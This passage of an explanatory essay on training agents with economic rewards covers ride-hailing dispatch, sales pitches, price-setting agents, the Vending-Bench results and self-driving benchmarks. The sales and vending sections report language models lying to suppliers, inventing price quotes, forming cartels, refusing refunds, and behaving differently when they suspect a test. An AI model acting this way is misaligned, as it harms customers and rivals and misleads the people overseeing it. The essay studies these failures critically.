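Both DiDi agents delay offers more often at night and in areas with few orders. Extra waiting may create better matches in these cases, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but only if a better driver appears, which is less likely where drivers are few. Their agent also delays more matches with long pickups or long waits than its predecessor did, although the largest change was only 0.28 percentage points. The predecessor's reward had included a term to discourage delays after long waits.

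The published results compare cities with each other and peak hours with other times, but they don't compare busy districts with quiet ones. Completed trips rose by 0.78% at peak hours and 0.43% at other times. An earlier DiDi dispatcher, the subject of *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), raised total driver income by about 1.3% in tests in several cities, but total income can rise even if income in quiet districts falls.

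A platform could check this by measuring waiting times and unserved requests in each district. If quiet districts have longer waits or more unserved requests, it could require that, say, 90% of requests in every district be served. It could then calculate the fare income it loses for each extra passenger served, and ask the city whether the service is worth that price.

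## What happens when agents are rewarded for sales or profit

Amazon's ordering agent controlled only quantities. An agent that writes sales pitches, haggles with suppliers or answers complaints has more ways to make money, and people object to some of them even when the accounts are correct. A seller who misleads a customer makes real money, unlike a car that waits at green lights to collect points that are worth nothing to anyone.

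### Why correct accounts are not enough

Economists first studied this problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Suppose a salesperson can spend each hour either selling or helping earlier customers. A salesperson who doesn't mind either task might split the day between them on a fixed salary, but with a commission on sales, each hour spent helping means lost income. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay only a fixed wage, even when sales are easy to measure.

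A fixed wage works only if the employee does some of the unmeasured work anyway. An agent trained from scratch on its reward alone won't do that. A language model might, because its developers usually train it to be helpful and honest before anyone rewards it for sales. Rewarding it for sales can then weaken those habits.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed a reward that leaves out some of the things people value. They assumed that everything people value competes for limited resources. The best policy under such a reward puts as many resources as it can into the rewarded outcomes and pushes the others as low as they will go. The agent may do good at first, while it can still improve the rewarded outcomes without reducing the others. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out conditions under which people end up worse off than before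 the agent started.

In an invented example that shows both stages, an agent tries four sales pitches for the same product. The buyers' losses come from believing false claims.

| Pitch | Seller's profit (euros) | Buyers' losses (euros) | Profit minus losses (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but dull | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Accurate and clear | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Slightly exaggerated | 175 | 30 | 145 |
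| False | 190 | 150 | 40 |

An agent rewarded for profit moves down the table, because each row has a higher profit than the one above. The first step harms nobody, but each later step adds 15 euros of profit and costs the buyers more than 15 euros. The seller's accounts are correct in every row, but they leave out the buyers' losses, an external cost, so someone who watched only the profit would see steady progress.

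### Models trained to sell

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that trained language models on economic success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had each of two small models, Qwen and Llama, write competing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, based on a factual description of each product. Another language model played 20 buyers with different personalities, who read two pitches and chose one. They then trained the seller model on the pitch most buyers preferred, which amounts to a reward of one point for winning and none for losing. In a second version, the seller also learned to predict the buyers' comments.

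GPT-4o, a larger model, compared the finished pitches with the product descriptions and flagged any misrepresentation. Human evaluators checked how accurate its verdicts were.

| Model and training | How often buyers chose it over the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
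| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Llama's gain in sales looks real. In El and Zou's study, people shown pairs of descriptions preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

The evidence on honesty is weaker. The test used 1,024 products, so the increases in misrepresentation amount to between one and five extra misleading pitches for each trained model. Misrepresentation rose most in Qwen, whose sales hardly changed. The paper's best-known result, a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by 14% more deceptive marketing, combines two training runs. The run that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the run with 14% more misrepresentation gained 5.9 points.

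El and Zou ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training, simulated readers preferred them, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Readers also preferred Llama's posts after training, but their share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across both models and all three tasks, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Training on popularity therefore seems to make harmful content more common, but the size of the effect varies widely.

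One reason is that the reward didn't account for anything after the sale. The simulated buyers chose between pitches but never received the goods, so nobody returned a disappointing product or left a bad review. A real shop would bear some of those costs later. Rewarding the agent for sales minus returns would include them, but the reward would come weeks later and still leave out the losses of customers who never complain.

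In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used actual profit as the reward. Their agent sells several similar products to several simulated buyers, each of whom wants at most one. The agent isn't told how much each buyer is willing to pay. It can send only a limited number of messages in total, so it has to decide whom to talk to as well as what to offer. At the end, its reward is based on the seller's surplus, which is the prices buyers paid minus the cost of the goods.

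The trained agent earned at least as much surplus as far larger models. It also learned to match products with the buyers who valued them most, although matching wasn't part of the reward. This favours economic rewards, because the designers didn't have to write rules about good matches.

But an agent can increase the seller's surplus either by bargaining harder or by finding a buyer who values the product more. Suppose a product costs the seller 60 euros and a buyer values it at 100. Raising the price from 70 to 95 increases the seller's surplus from 10 to 35, while the total gain to buyer and seller stays at 40. Finding a buyer who values the product at 130 increases the total gain to 70. The reward counts each euro of seller's surplus the same in both cases.

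Liu and colleagues measured how often the agent broke the rules of the negotiation, how much of the possible surplus it captured, how often it sold to the buyer who valued a product most, and how often it offered products to the right buyers. They did not measure whether the agent told the truth. The experiment therefore shows that training on profit can produce a skilled negotiator, but not whether the agent succeeds partly by lying.

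### Learning to keep prices high

An agent can also raise its profit at the buyers' expense without writing anything. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained simple reinforcement learning agents to set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw the latest prices, chose its next one and received its own profit as the reward. The agents could not send messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

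They nevertheless learned to charge more than the competitive price. With two sellers, profits typically rose most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of such a price war makes collusion stable.

Suppose two machines sell 100 bottles of water a day between them, and each bottle costs $1.50. If both charge $2.15, each sells 50 bottles and earns $32.50 a day. If one drops its price to $2.14 and takes all the customers, it earns $64, a gain of $31.50. If the other responds by forcing the price down to $1.60, each earns only $5 a day, which is $27.50 less than at $2.15. After two days of retaliation, the machine that undercut has lost more than it gained.

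The threat of retaliation deters undercutting only if the agent gives enough weight to future profit. With a discount factor of 0.5 per day, even endless retaliation would cost the undercutter only 27.50 in present value, so undercutting would still be profitable. Calvano and colleagues also found less collusion when their agents discounted the future more heavily. A high discount factor would help the truck value its payment on arrival, but it can also help pricing agents overcharge.

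These agents had no language and no human examples of cartels to copy, so the profit reward and repeated contact were enough to produce high prices. But they learned in a small, stable market and needed a very large number of rounds. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found high prices among language models that can see one another's prices. It also cites a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues in which the effect weakened when the agents differed from each other, as competing firms' agents usually would.

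### Models told to make money

Much of the recent publicity about AI models running shops ruthlessly concerns models that were not trained for the job. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that the only measure of success is its bank balance at the end of the year. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

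Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ended the year with an average of 11,182 dollars, a record when the model came out in July 2026. Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that Opus 5 earned this running a machine alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links the figure to the competitive runs. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about 7,000 dollars, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about 7,400, according to TechFeed.

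Most of the reported misconduct happened in the Arena, where it did not lead to a win. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both amounts cover six games, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 roughly $108 a game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance.

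GPT-5.6 Sol won, but it did not always play fair. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which it persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification. Management sent an automatic reply and did nothing.

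Andon Labs' September 2026 results include several newer models. The table lists their average balances from solo runs alongside the conduct described in these reports, some of it from the Arena.

| Model | Average solo balance (dollars) | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
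| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined cartels, ignored refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | Paid refunds, proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

The most successful model was honest, so a high balance doesn't require lying. But comparing the models can't show whether lying is profitable, because they differ in many other ways. In a clearer case, Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a can of soda and had asked to pay $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then falsely told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price, saving it 35 cents a can. An honest request might have achieved the same. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, got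 40% off after falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier, according to Claude World.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes memory errors, which are common in a simulation with thousands of messages.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and showed none of their other misconduct. It also earned less than Opus 4.7, but did much better when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it could do. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory and forced it to compress its records more often. Some of the lost profit may therefore have come from lost information,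 although the model is sometimes taken as evidence that honesty reduces profit.

### Emails between rivals

A company blog's examples aren't enough to tell how common such behaviour is. Li and colleagues, who include Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, examined all 2,583 emails between agents in 20 Arena games with 13 different models. A language model first classified each email. A program then compared the email's factual claims with the simulator's records, and another language model looked for signs of intent in the sender's reasoning.

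About 325 of the emails, or 12.6%, were classed as misaligned. These appeared in all 20 games, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one. Most contained false claims, and far fewer proposed collusion. Two other models repeated the classification with similar results.

Unlike Andon Labs' count of lies, this count includes false claims that were honest mistakes. It also covers only emails between agents, so it leaves out refused refunds and invented quotes to suppliers. Ordinary price cuts and joint purchases to meet a supplier's minimum order don't count.

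The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had earlier sent the writer a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high if the writer was short of stock. Either increase in odds would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. Better-performing models were no more likely to send misaligned emails than weaker ones. These are correlations, as Li and colleagues stress, but they suggest that a test with plenty of stock and honest partners would understate how often agents send misaligned emails.

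### From an instruction to a training reward

In Vending-Bench, the bank balance was a goal in the models' instructions, not a reward they were trained on. Their behaviour came from earlier training, so the results can't show that an economic reward makes an agent dishonest, although some reports treat them as evidence that it does.

They do show which behaviors such a reward could strengthen. Training can strengthen only behavior the agent tries, so it can't reinforce lying in an agent that never lies. Opus 5.5 already invents price quotes, and in at least one case it then got the price it had invented. If a developer rewarded it for its final balance, successful lies would raise the return, and the algorithm would tend to make them more frequent. Training GPT-6 Astra instead might avoid this until the agent happened to try a false claim that worked.

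El and Zou tested this step directly, but only with small models, single messages and one round of training. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a leading model on a year of profit and measures its honesty before and after.

### Does the model think it is a game?

Some defenders reply that the models behave badly because they know nobody will be hurt, and there is some evidence for this. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation. But the same model refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended more on how easily someone could detect an offence than on how much harm it would do.

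Awareness of a test can also improve behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that telling the model in one sentence that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% on a task that tempts models to cheat. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The research took a couple of days and tested one sentence on one task, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference between the models.

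These two results are compatible if a model can hold two beliefs about a simulation: that the customers are fake, which removes a reason to treat them well, and that someone is grading its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave. A test can encourage either belief, so the model may behave better or worse in the test than it would in a real shop.

Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test when it ran the vending machine. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled details of the benchmark from a research paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and doubted that customers' complaints were genuine. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

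Tests with real money would be more informative. In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five real online businesses with 1,000 dollars apiece. All 15 lost money during the 77-hour test, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of 89 dollars and no sales. Ranking by profit favoured the agent that did the least, much as the truck's reward favoured standing still. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, which removed two of the easiest ways to misbehave, so the test gives little evidence of what the models would do for money without those rules.

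Agents usually learn in simulators because mistakes there do little harm. Even if a model cheats there because the customers are fake, the reward still strengthens the cheating, and the model may carry that behavior into a job with real customers.

### Does the prompt invite ruthlessness?

Another reply is that the models are only following instructions. Claude World quotes the test's instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. A person given that instruction in a game might well bluff and break deals too.

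The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Opus 5.5 kept rejecting the cartels that Opus 5 had joined. Li and colleagues also searched the 52 of 58 stored Arena instructions that a program could read and found no mention of deception or collusion. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

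Clearer instructions would probably help, but an instruction can conflict with the reward, and only the reward changes the model. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a separate test cited by TechRepublic, telling models not to coerce others reduced their worst behaviour. El and Zou's sellers were told to be truthful, yet their misrepresentation still rose during training.

The ruthless prompt is also quite an accurate stand-in for an economic reward. A reward that counts only money counts it equally when the agent lies to earn it, so it sets much the same goal as "whatever it takes". Anyone who finds the prompt unreasonable has the same reason to object to the reward.

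### Putting a price on dishonesty

The most practical reply is to add the missing costs. If the agent in the pitch example also paid for the buyers' losses, the accurate and clear pitch would score highest, with 160 euros. Unpaid refunds look easy to handle this way. In one game, according to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Subtracting each refund the agent owes but doesn't pay would remove that saving.

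The price has to cover enough of the harm, though. Suppose the seller learns of only a third of the buyers' losses, through returns and complaints. The false pitch then scores 190 − 50 = 140, and the agent avoids it. But the slightly exaggerated pitch scores 175 − 10 = 165, which beats the accurate one. Incomplete pricing stops the worst fraud but still rewards mild exaggeration, which is also the hardest to notice.

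Fines have a similar weakness, because lying is still profitable whenever the gain is larger than the expected fine. If Opus 5.5's false quote saved 35 cents on each of 500 sodas, it would gain 175 dollars. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 1,750 dollars to make the lie unprofitable. The agent can also respond to a fine by becoming harder to catch instead of more honest.

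Misconduct is easiest to detect when there are records to check. A vending machine operator has a record of what it paid for its sodas, so a program could check any claim about that price before an email is sent. Li and colleagues used a program to check claims about identity, prices, stock, cash and past actions. But they had to leave out claims about cash balances during the day, because the balance kept changing and the program flagged too many honest statements. Records also can't show whether an email creates false urgency or exploits a rival's distress.

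Human checkers can miss lies too. peralice at first thought an automatic grader had wrongly marked several of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. A reward based on that first impression would have rewarded the model for a convincing lie. A hard limit is more suitable than a fine for lies that no gain could justify, but both depend on detecting the lies.

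Setting a penalty for collusion is even harder. Li and colleagues explain that competition law treats an agreement between rivals as the offence. A penalty based on the law could therefore apply to an email that proposes a minimum price, but Calvano and colleagues' agents never exchanged messages and only responded to each other's prices. A designer could instead subtract from the reward what buyers lose when prices rise above the competitive level, but this requires estimating the competitive price, and a seller has little reason to include such a term in its own agent's reward.

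## How to judge whether trained behaviour is what people expect

A high return after training shows only that the agent is good at collecting its reward. The reward may leave out something people care about, such as losses to buyers the agent misleads, and the training conditions may have been easier than the real ones. To find out whether people would accept the behaviour, a designer has to score the agent on the real objective, test it in unfamiliar conditions, compare it with people, and ask the people it affects.

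### Scoring the agent on the real objective

An agent's final score should not include extra reward that was added to help it learn, because that reward can make a loss look like a profit. The best truck agent that Pathare and colleagues trained with a monetary reward learned with its payment for arriving multiplied by 36. Without discounting, and ignoring the small penalty for lane changes, its driving earns about 87 euros per trip under that reward. With the actual payment, the same driving loses about 8.8 euros per trip.

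### Driving among strangers

Many driving agents learn by self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle in the simulation. The designer doesn't need a separate model of other drivers, and the traffic becomes more skilled as the agent does. But the agent practises only with drivers like itself.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a test built to measure how much this matters. It starts from recorded traffic scenes of about nine seconds. One set has 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merging and turning across traffic, and another has 1,000 random scenes. Researchers can then put the same car into the same scene with different kinds of traffic around it.

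The same network was trained on two rewards. The simple reward gives one point for reaching the destination and subtracts points for a collision or for leaving the road. The rich reward adds terms for comfort, lane alignment, staying near the lane centre, moving forwards and not reversing. A quick calculation by hand shows that the simple reward does little to discourage risk. It subtracts 1.5 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, so driving has a higher average return than standing still at any crash risk below 40%.

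Both drivers caused few collisions when driving among copies of themselves. In traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the truck experiment, the simple-reward driver caused about ten times as many, and the increase was even larger for the rich-reward driver. Neither driver improved steadily in this unfamiliar traffic over 100 billion training steps, so more training of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

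The table shows how often the simple-reward driver caused a collision in each kind of traffic.

| Surrounding traffic | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aggressive trained drivers | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Normal trained drivers | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Rule-based drivers | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| A model that imitates people | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Cautious trained drivers | 5.9% | 2.1% |
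| Recordings of human drivers | 21.2% | 9.5% |

The last row overstates the danger, because a recorded driver can't brake or swerve when the test car does something new. Under the rules for assigning blame, the test car is usually not at fault when another car hits it from behind, but it is at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. The other rows aren't affected by recorded cars that can't react, and they still differ by a factor of more than ten in the interactive scenes. The driver did worse among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones, possibly because its own copies had also driven assertively. A designer who tested it only in aggressive traffic would have missed most of the problem.

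BehaviorBench also calculates an overall score, which is zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to arrive. In interactive scenes with rule-based traffic, the simple-reward driver scored 47 and a car-following program scored 15, although the simple-reward driver caused more than twice as many collisions (4.0% against 1.7%). The car-following program scored lower because it arrived in only 15% of the scenes. A car that is too slow to arrive gets the same zero as one that crashes, so a designer should report collisions and arrivals separately.

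The simple-reward driver also gave a rough ride. On the nuPlan benchmark it scored 39 for comfort, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner that tries out 15 versions of car-following and picks the best. It made slightly more progress along the route than the planner did. It was rewarded for progress but not for comfort.

Another part of the system can sometimes handle an outcome that the reward leaves out. Distelzweig and colleagues improved comfort without changing the reward by combining the learned driver with a rule-based planner. The planner drives until none of its options is acceptable, and then the learned driver takes over. The combined system scored 92 for comfort and slightly beat the rule-based planner's overall score.

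### Training on many rewards at once

Self-play can produce more varied traffic if the copies have different goals. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulator called GigaFlow. The reward has nine terms, including ones for arriving, avoiding collisions, comfort, lane position and stopping at red lights. At the start of each attempt, every simulated road user receives its own random weights for most of these terms. The policy takes as input the reward weights of the road user it controls, but not those of the others.

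A single network therefore learns many driving styles. Some of the simulated drivers are careful, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The researchers also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. An agent that relies on everyone else behaving sensibly will crash often in such traffic. After training, a designer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

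GigaFlow's agent trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days, without recorded human driving. It beat the best specialised programs on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged that it caused, and could have avoided, only five of them. The other traffic in those scenes was rule-based, so the agent handled unfamiliar traffic far better than the BehaviorBench drivers did. Distelzweig and colleagues also credit the varied rewards, but GigaFlow's agent had about ten times as much practice as theirs, which may explain part of the difference.

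In a separate test in GigaFlow, with the weights set for safety, the agents averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometres of driving between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. But the simulated agents drove among copies of themselves, all set to be safe, which is the easiest kind of traffic in BehaviorBench. They also averaged only about 20 km/h.

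The three benchmarks define good driving differently. In CARLA, running a red light is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights but does penalise hard braking, so an agent can raise its score by running a light instead of braking hard for it. Winning on all three is impressive, but someone still has to decide which definition matches what people expect.

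Discounting makes later rewards count for less, so at a long enough red light an agent would gain more by driving through than by waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, and they report that the agent still waited at longer ones in the benchmarks.

Others have found the result hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents trained in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. In the researchers' own test scenes, the agents almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. But they did worse than GigaFlow's agent on CARLA and Waymax. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to make room.

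### How closely an agent resembles people

Other road users have to predict what a vehicle will do, and they are used to human drivers. An agent that drives safely among copies of itself can still confuse these road users if it doesn't drive like a human. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

Researchers often measure how closely an agent's driving resembles human driving with a realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The agent controls all the vehicles in a recorded scene and plays it out 32 times. A program compares the speeds, accelerations, distances, collisions and positions on the road with those in the recording. In BehaviorBench, random actions scored 0.41 and the recorded human driving scored 0.80, so most of the scale goes unused.

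| Driver | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Simple reward | 0.64 |
| Adjustable rich reward, cautious setting | 0.65 |
| Adjustable rich reward, aggressive setting | 0.67–0.68 |
| Adjustable rich reward, normal setting | 0.68 |
| Rule-based car-following | 0.67 |
| Imitation model | 0.74 |
| Recorded human driving | 0.80 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the richer reward makes driving more human-like, but the evidence for this is modest. The adjustable drivers also trained on many different weightings, as in GigaFlow, so the extra terms may not account for all of the improvement. A simple car-following formula, which involves no reward, did about as well.

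The order reverses when the drivers are judged by their distance from where the human driver had been at the same moment. In the interactive scenes, this distance averaged about 6.5 metres for the simple-reward driver and about 9.5 metres for the driver on the normal setting. A driver can therefore stay closer to a person's position while accelerating and braking in a way that no person would.

GigaFlow's agent scored 0.62 for realism, but on different scenes, so this doesn't show that it was less human-like than the simple-reward driver.

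Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, object that GigaFlow's nine reward terms took a lot of individual tuning. They instead used a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To make the driving more human, they first trained a small model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. During self-play, they penalised the agent for giving actions very different probabilities from that model's. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar penalty, for straying from a trusted policy, to counter reward hacking.

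The table compares three drivers placed among recordings of people. The realism scores come from a separate test.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Imitation of 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The human data cut collisions by two thirds, but the car also left the road more often. The combined rate of the two failures therefore fell much less, from 2.7% without the data to 2.1% with it. The remaining collisions were milder, and the share in which the speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour at impact fell from 23% to 2%.

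The agent with human data also kept larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the agent trained by self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that discounting rewards an agent for arriving as early as possible, while a human driver usually just wants to be on time.

The imitation model drove the most like a human but caused more than twice as many collisions as the agent with 30 minutes of data, so a designer can't use realism as a measure of safety.

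Collision rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In random scenes with recorded human traffic, the self-play driver in BehaviorBench caused collisions 9.5% of the time and the one trained by Cornelisse and colleagues 2.1% of the time, although both had simple rewards and used the same simulator. Differences in training and scenes can evidently matter more than the difference a designer wants to measure, so it is safer to compare drivers within one study.

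Anyone who wants an agent to drive like people also has to decide which people it should imitate. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, points out that recorded traffic mixes calm and aggressive drivers. A single reward inferred from all of them can be an arbitrary average or can favour one style. Koev's method lets the designer choose how much weight the car gives to its effect on its neighbours. The method worked in small grid worlds and a simulated junction. Its main advantage is that a regulator could inspect the chosen weight, which is difficult when the car's treatment of other drivers is an unplanned result of its training data.

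### What passengers want

Passengers don't necessarily want a car that drives as they do. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, 15 students drove a simulator and later returned as passengers. Each rode with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the other cars so that the students would not recognise their own driving. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

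The students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, and they tended to believe that the style they liked was theirs. The style a student picked out as their own had little correlation with how that student had actually driven. So a passenger who asks for "a car that drives like me" may not want a copy of their real driving.

The sample was small, with only fifteen students in a simulator, most of them under 25. The larger survey reported in Insurance Journal and the 2024 simulator experiment on lane position broadly agree, apart from the survey's exception for people who already trusted the technology.

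People also judge a car's character, which the usual measures of realism and comfort don't cover. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that riders felt safer in a car they considered agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, rating its safety 8.9% to 13.8% higher depending on the trait and the rider. Riders who scored highly on these traits themselves felt least safe when the car seemed to have less of them.

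If passengers want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, a car that suits them should drive less like a human. The realism scores are consistent with this, since BehaviorBench's cautious setting scored lower than its normal and aggressive ones. A designer who picks the setting with the best realism score could therefore choose a car less cautious than passengers want.

Even so, passengers may not like this particular cautious setting. It caused slightly more collisions than the normal one, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. Another possible reason is that the cautious setting doubles the penalty for harsh braking and acceleration but keeps the same collision penalty. By a new calculation from the published weights, a car on the cautious setting loses at least 3 points for three seconds of hard braking, while for a collision at 5 metres per second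 it loses 3.5 points and the chance of the point for arriving. The car therefore has little reason to brake hard in an emergency. The setting is cautious about comfort, which is not what most passengers mean by "cautious".

### A trial on Interstate 24

Simulations can't show how real drivers respond to a trained agent. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a test in November 2022 in which researchers put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 in Nashville for five days. They wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave.

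*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) describes a field test that it calls the largest of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles up to 2023. Some of the cars used controllers trained with reinforcement learning, and others used controllers based on mathematical models of traffic.

To develop the learned controllers, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) replayed recorded journeys from Interstate 24 on a single simulated lane and trained agents to save energy by damping the waves (*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agents received the speed and distance of the car in front and some information about traffic further ahead. With only 4% of cars automated, fuel use fell by more than 15% on journeys with many waves.

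*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports field tests that suggest energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This is encouraging for rewards based on real costs, since every driver pays for energy. But much of the saving went to nearby drivers, and a reward based only on the owner's fuel costs would have left that part out, just as the truck's reward leaves out injuries to other people.

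Lower energy use doesn't show whether those drivers liked the controlled cars. A car that leaves a large gap can seem slow to the driver behind, and it gives others room to cut in. The savings in the simulation held up when Lichtlé and colleagues allowed lane changes, but a simulation can't show whether real drivers would be annoyed. The motorway has almost 300 cameras that record more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Researchers could use them to count how often people overtake a controlled car or cut in front of it, but they would have to ask drivers why they do so.

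### Asking the people affected

None of these studies had people rate an agent trained on real costs against one trained on a proxy. Pathare and colleagues trained truck-driving agents on both kinds of reward but asked nobody to judge the driving. Distelzweig and colleagues compared a simple reward with a rich one using only computed scores, and neither reward was in money. Basu and colleagues collected human ratings, but of driving styles that people had demonstrated, not of agents trained on different rewards.

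Asking people is technically simple. The designer shows them two agents in the same scene, in random order and without saying which is which, and asks which they would rather ride in or share the road with. If 60% of people really prefer one agent, about 200 independent comparisons give a good chance of showing that the preference isn't luck. Repeated answers from one person count for less than the same number of answers from different people.

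For a freight truck, the sample should include people outside the vehicle, mainly the drivers and cyclists around it, who may dislike a short gap that the haulier never notices. For a shop agent, it should include customers who were refused a refund as well as those who left happy.

Ratings can't replace crash statistics, because people can judge only what they experience. A passenger who has had ten smooth rides can't tell whether the car crashes once in a thousand trips or once in a hundred thousand.
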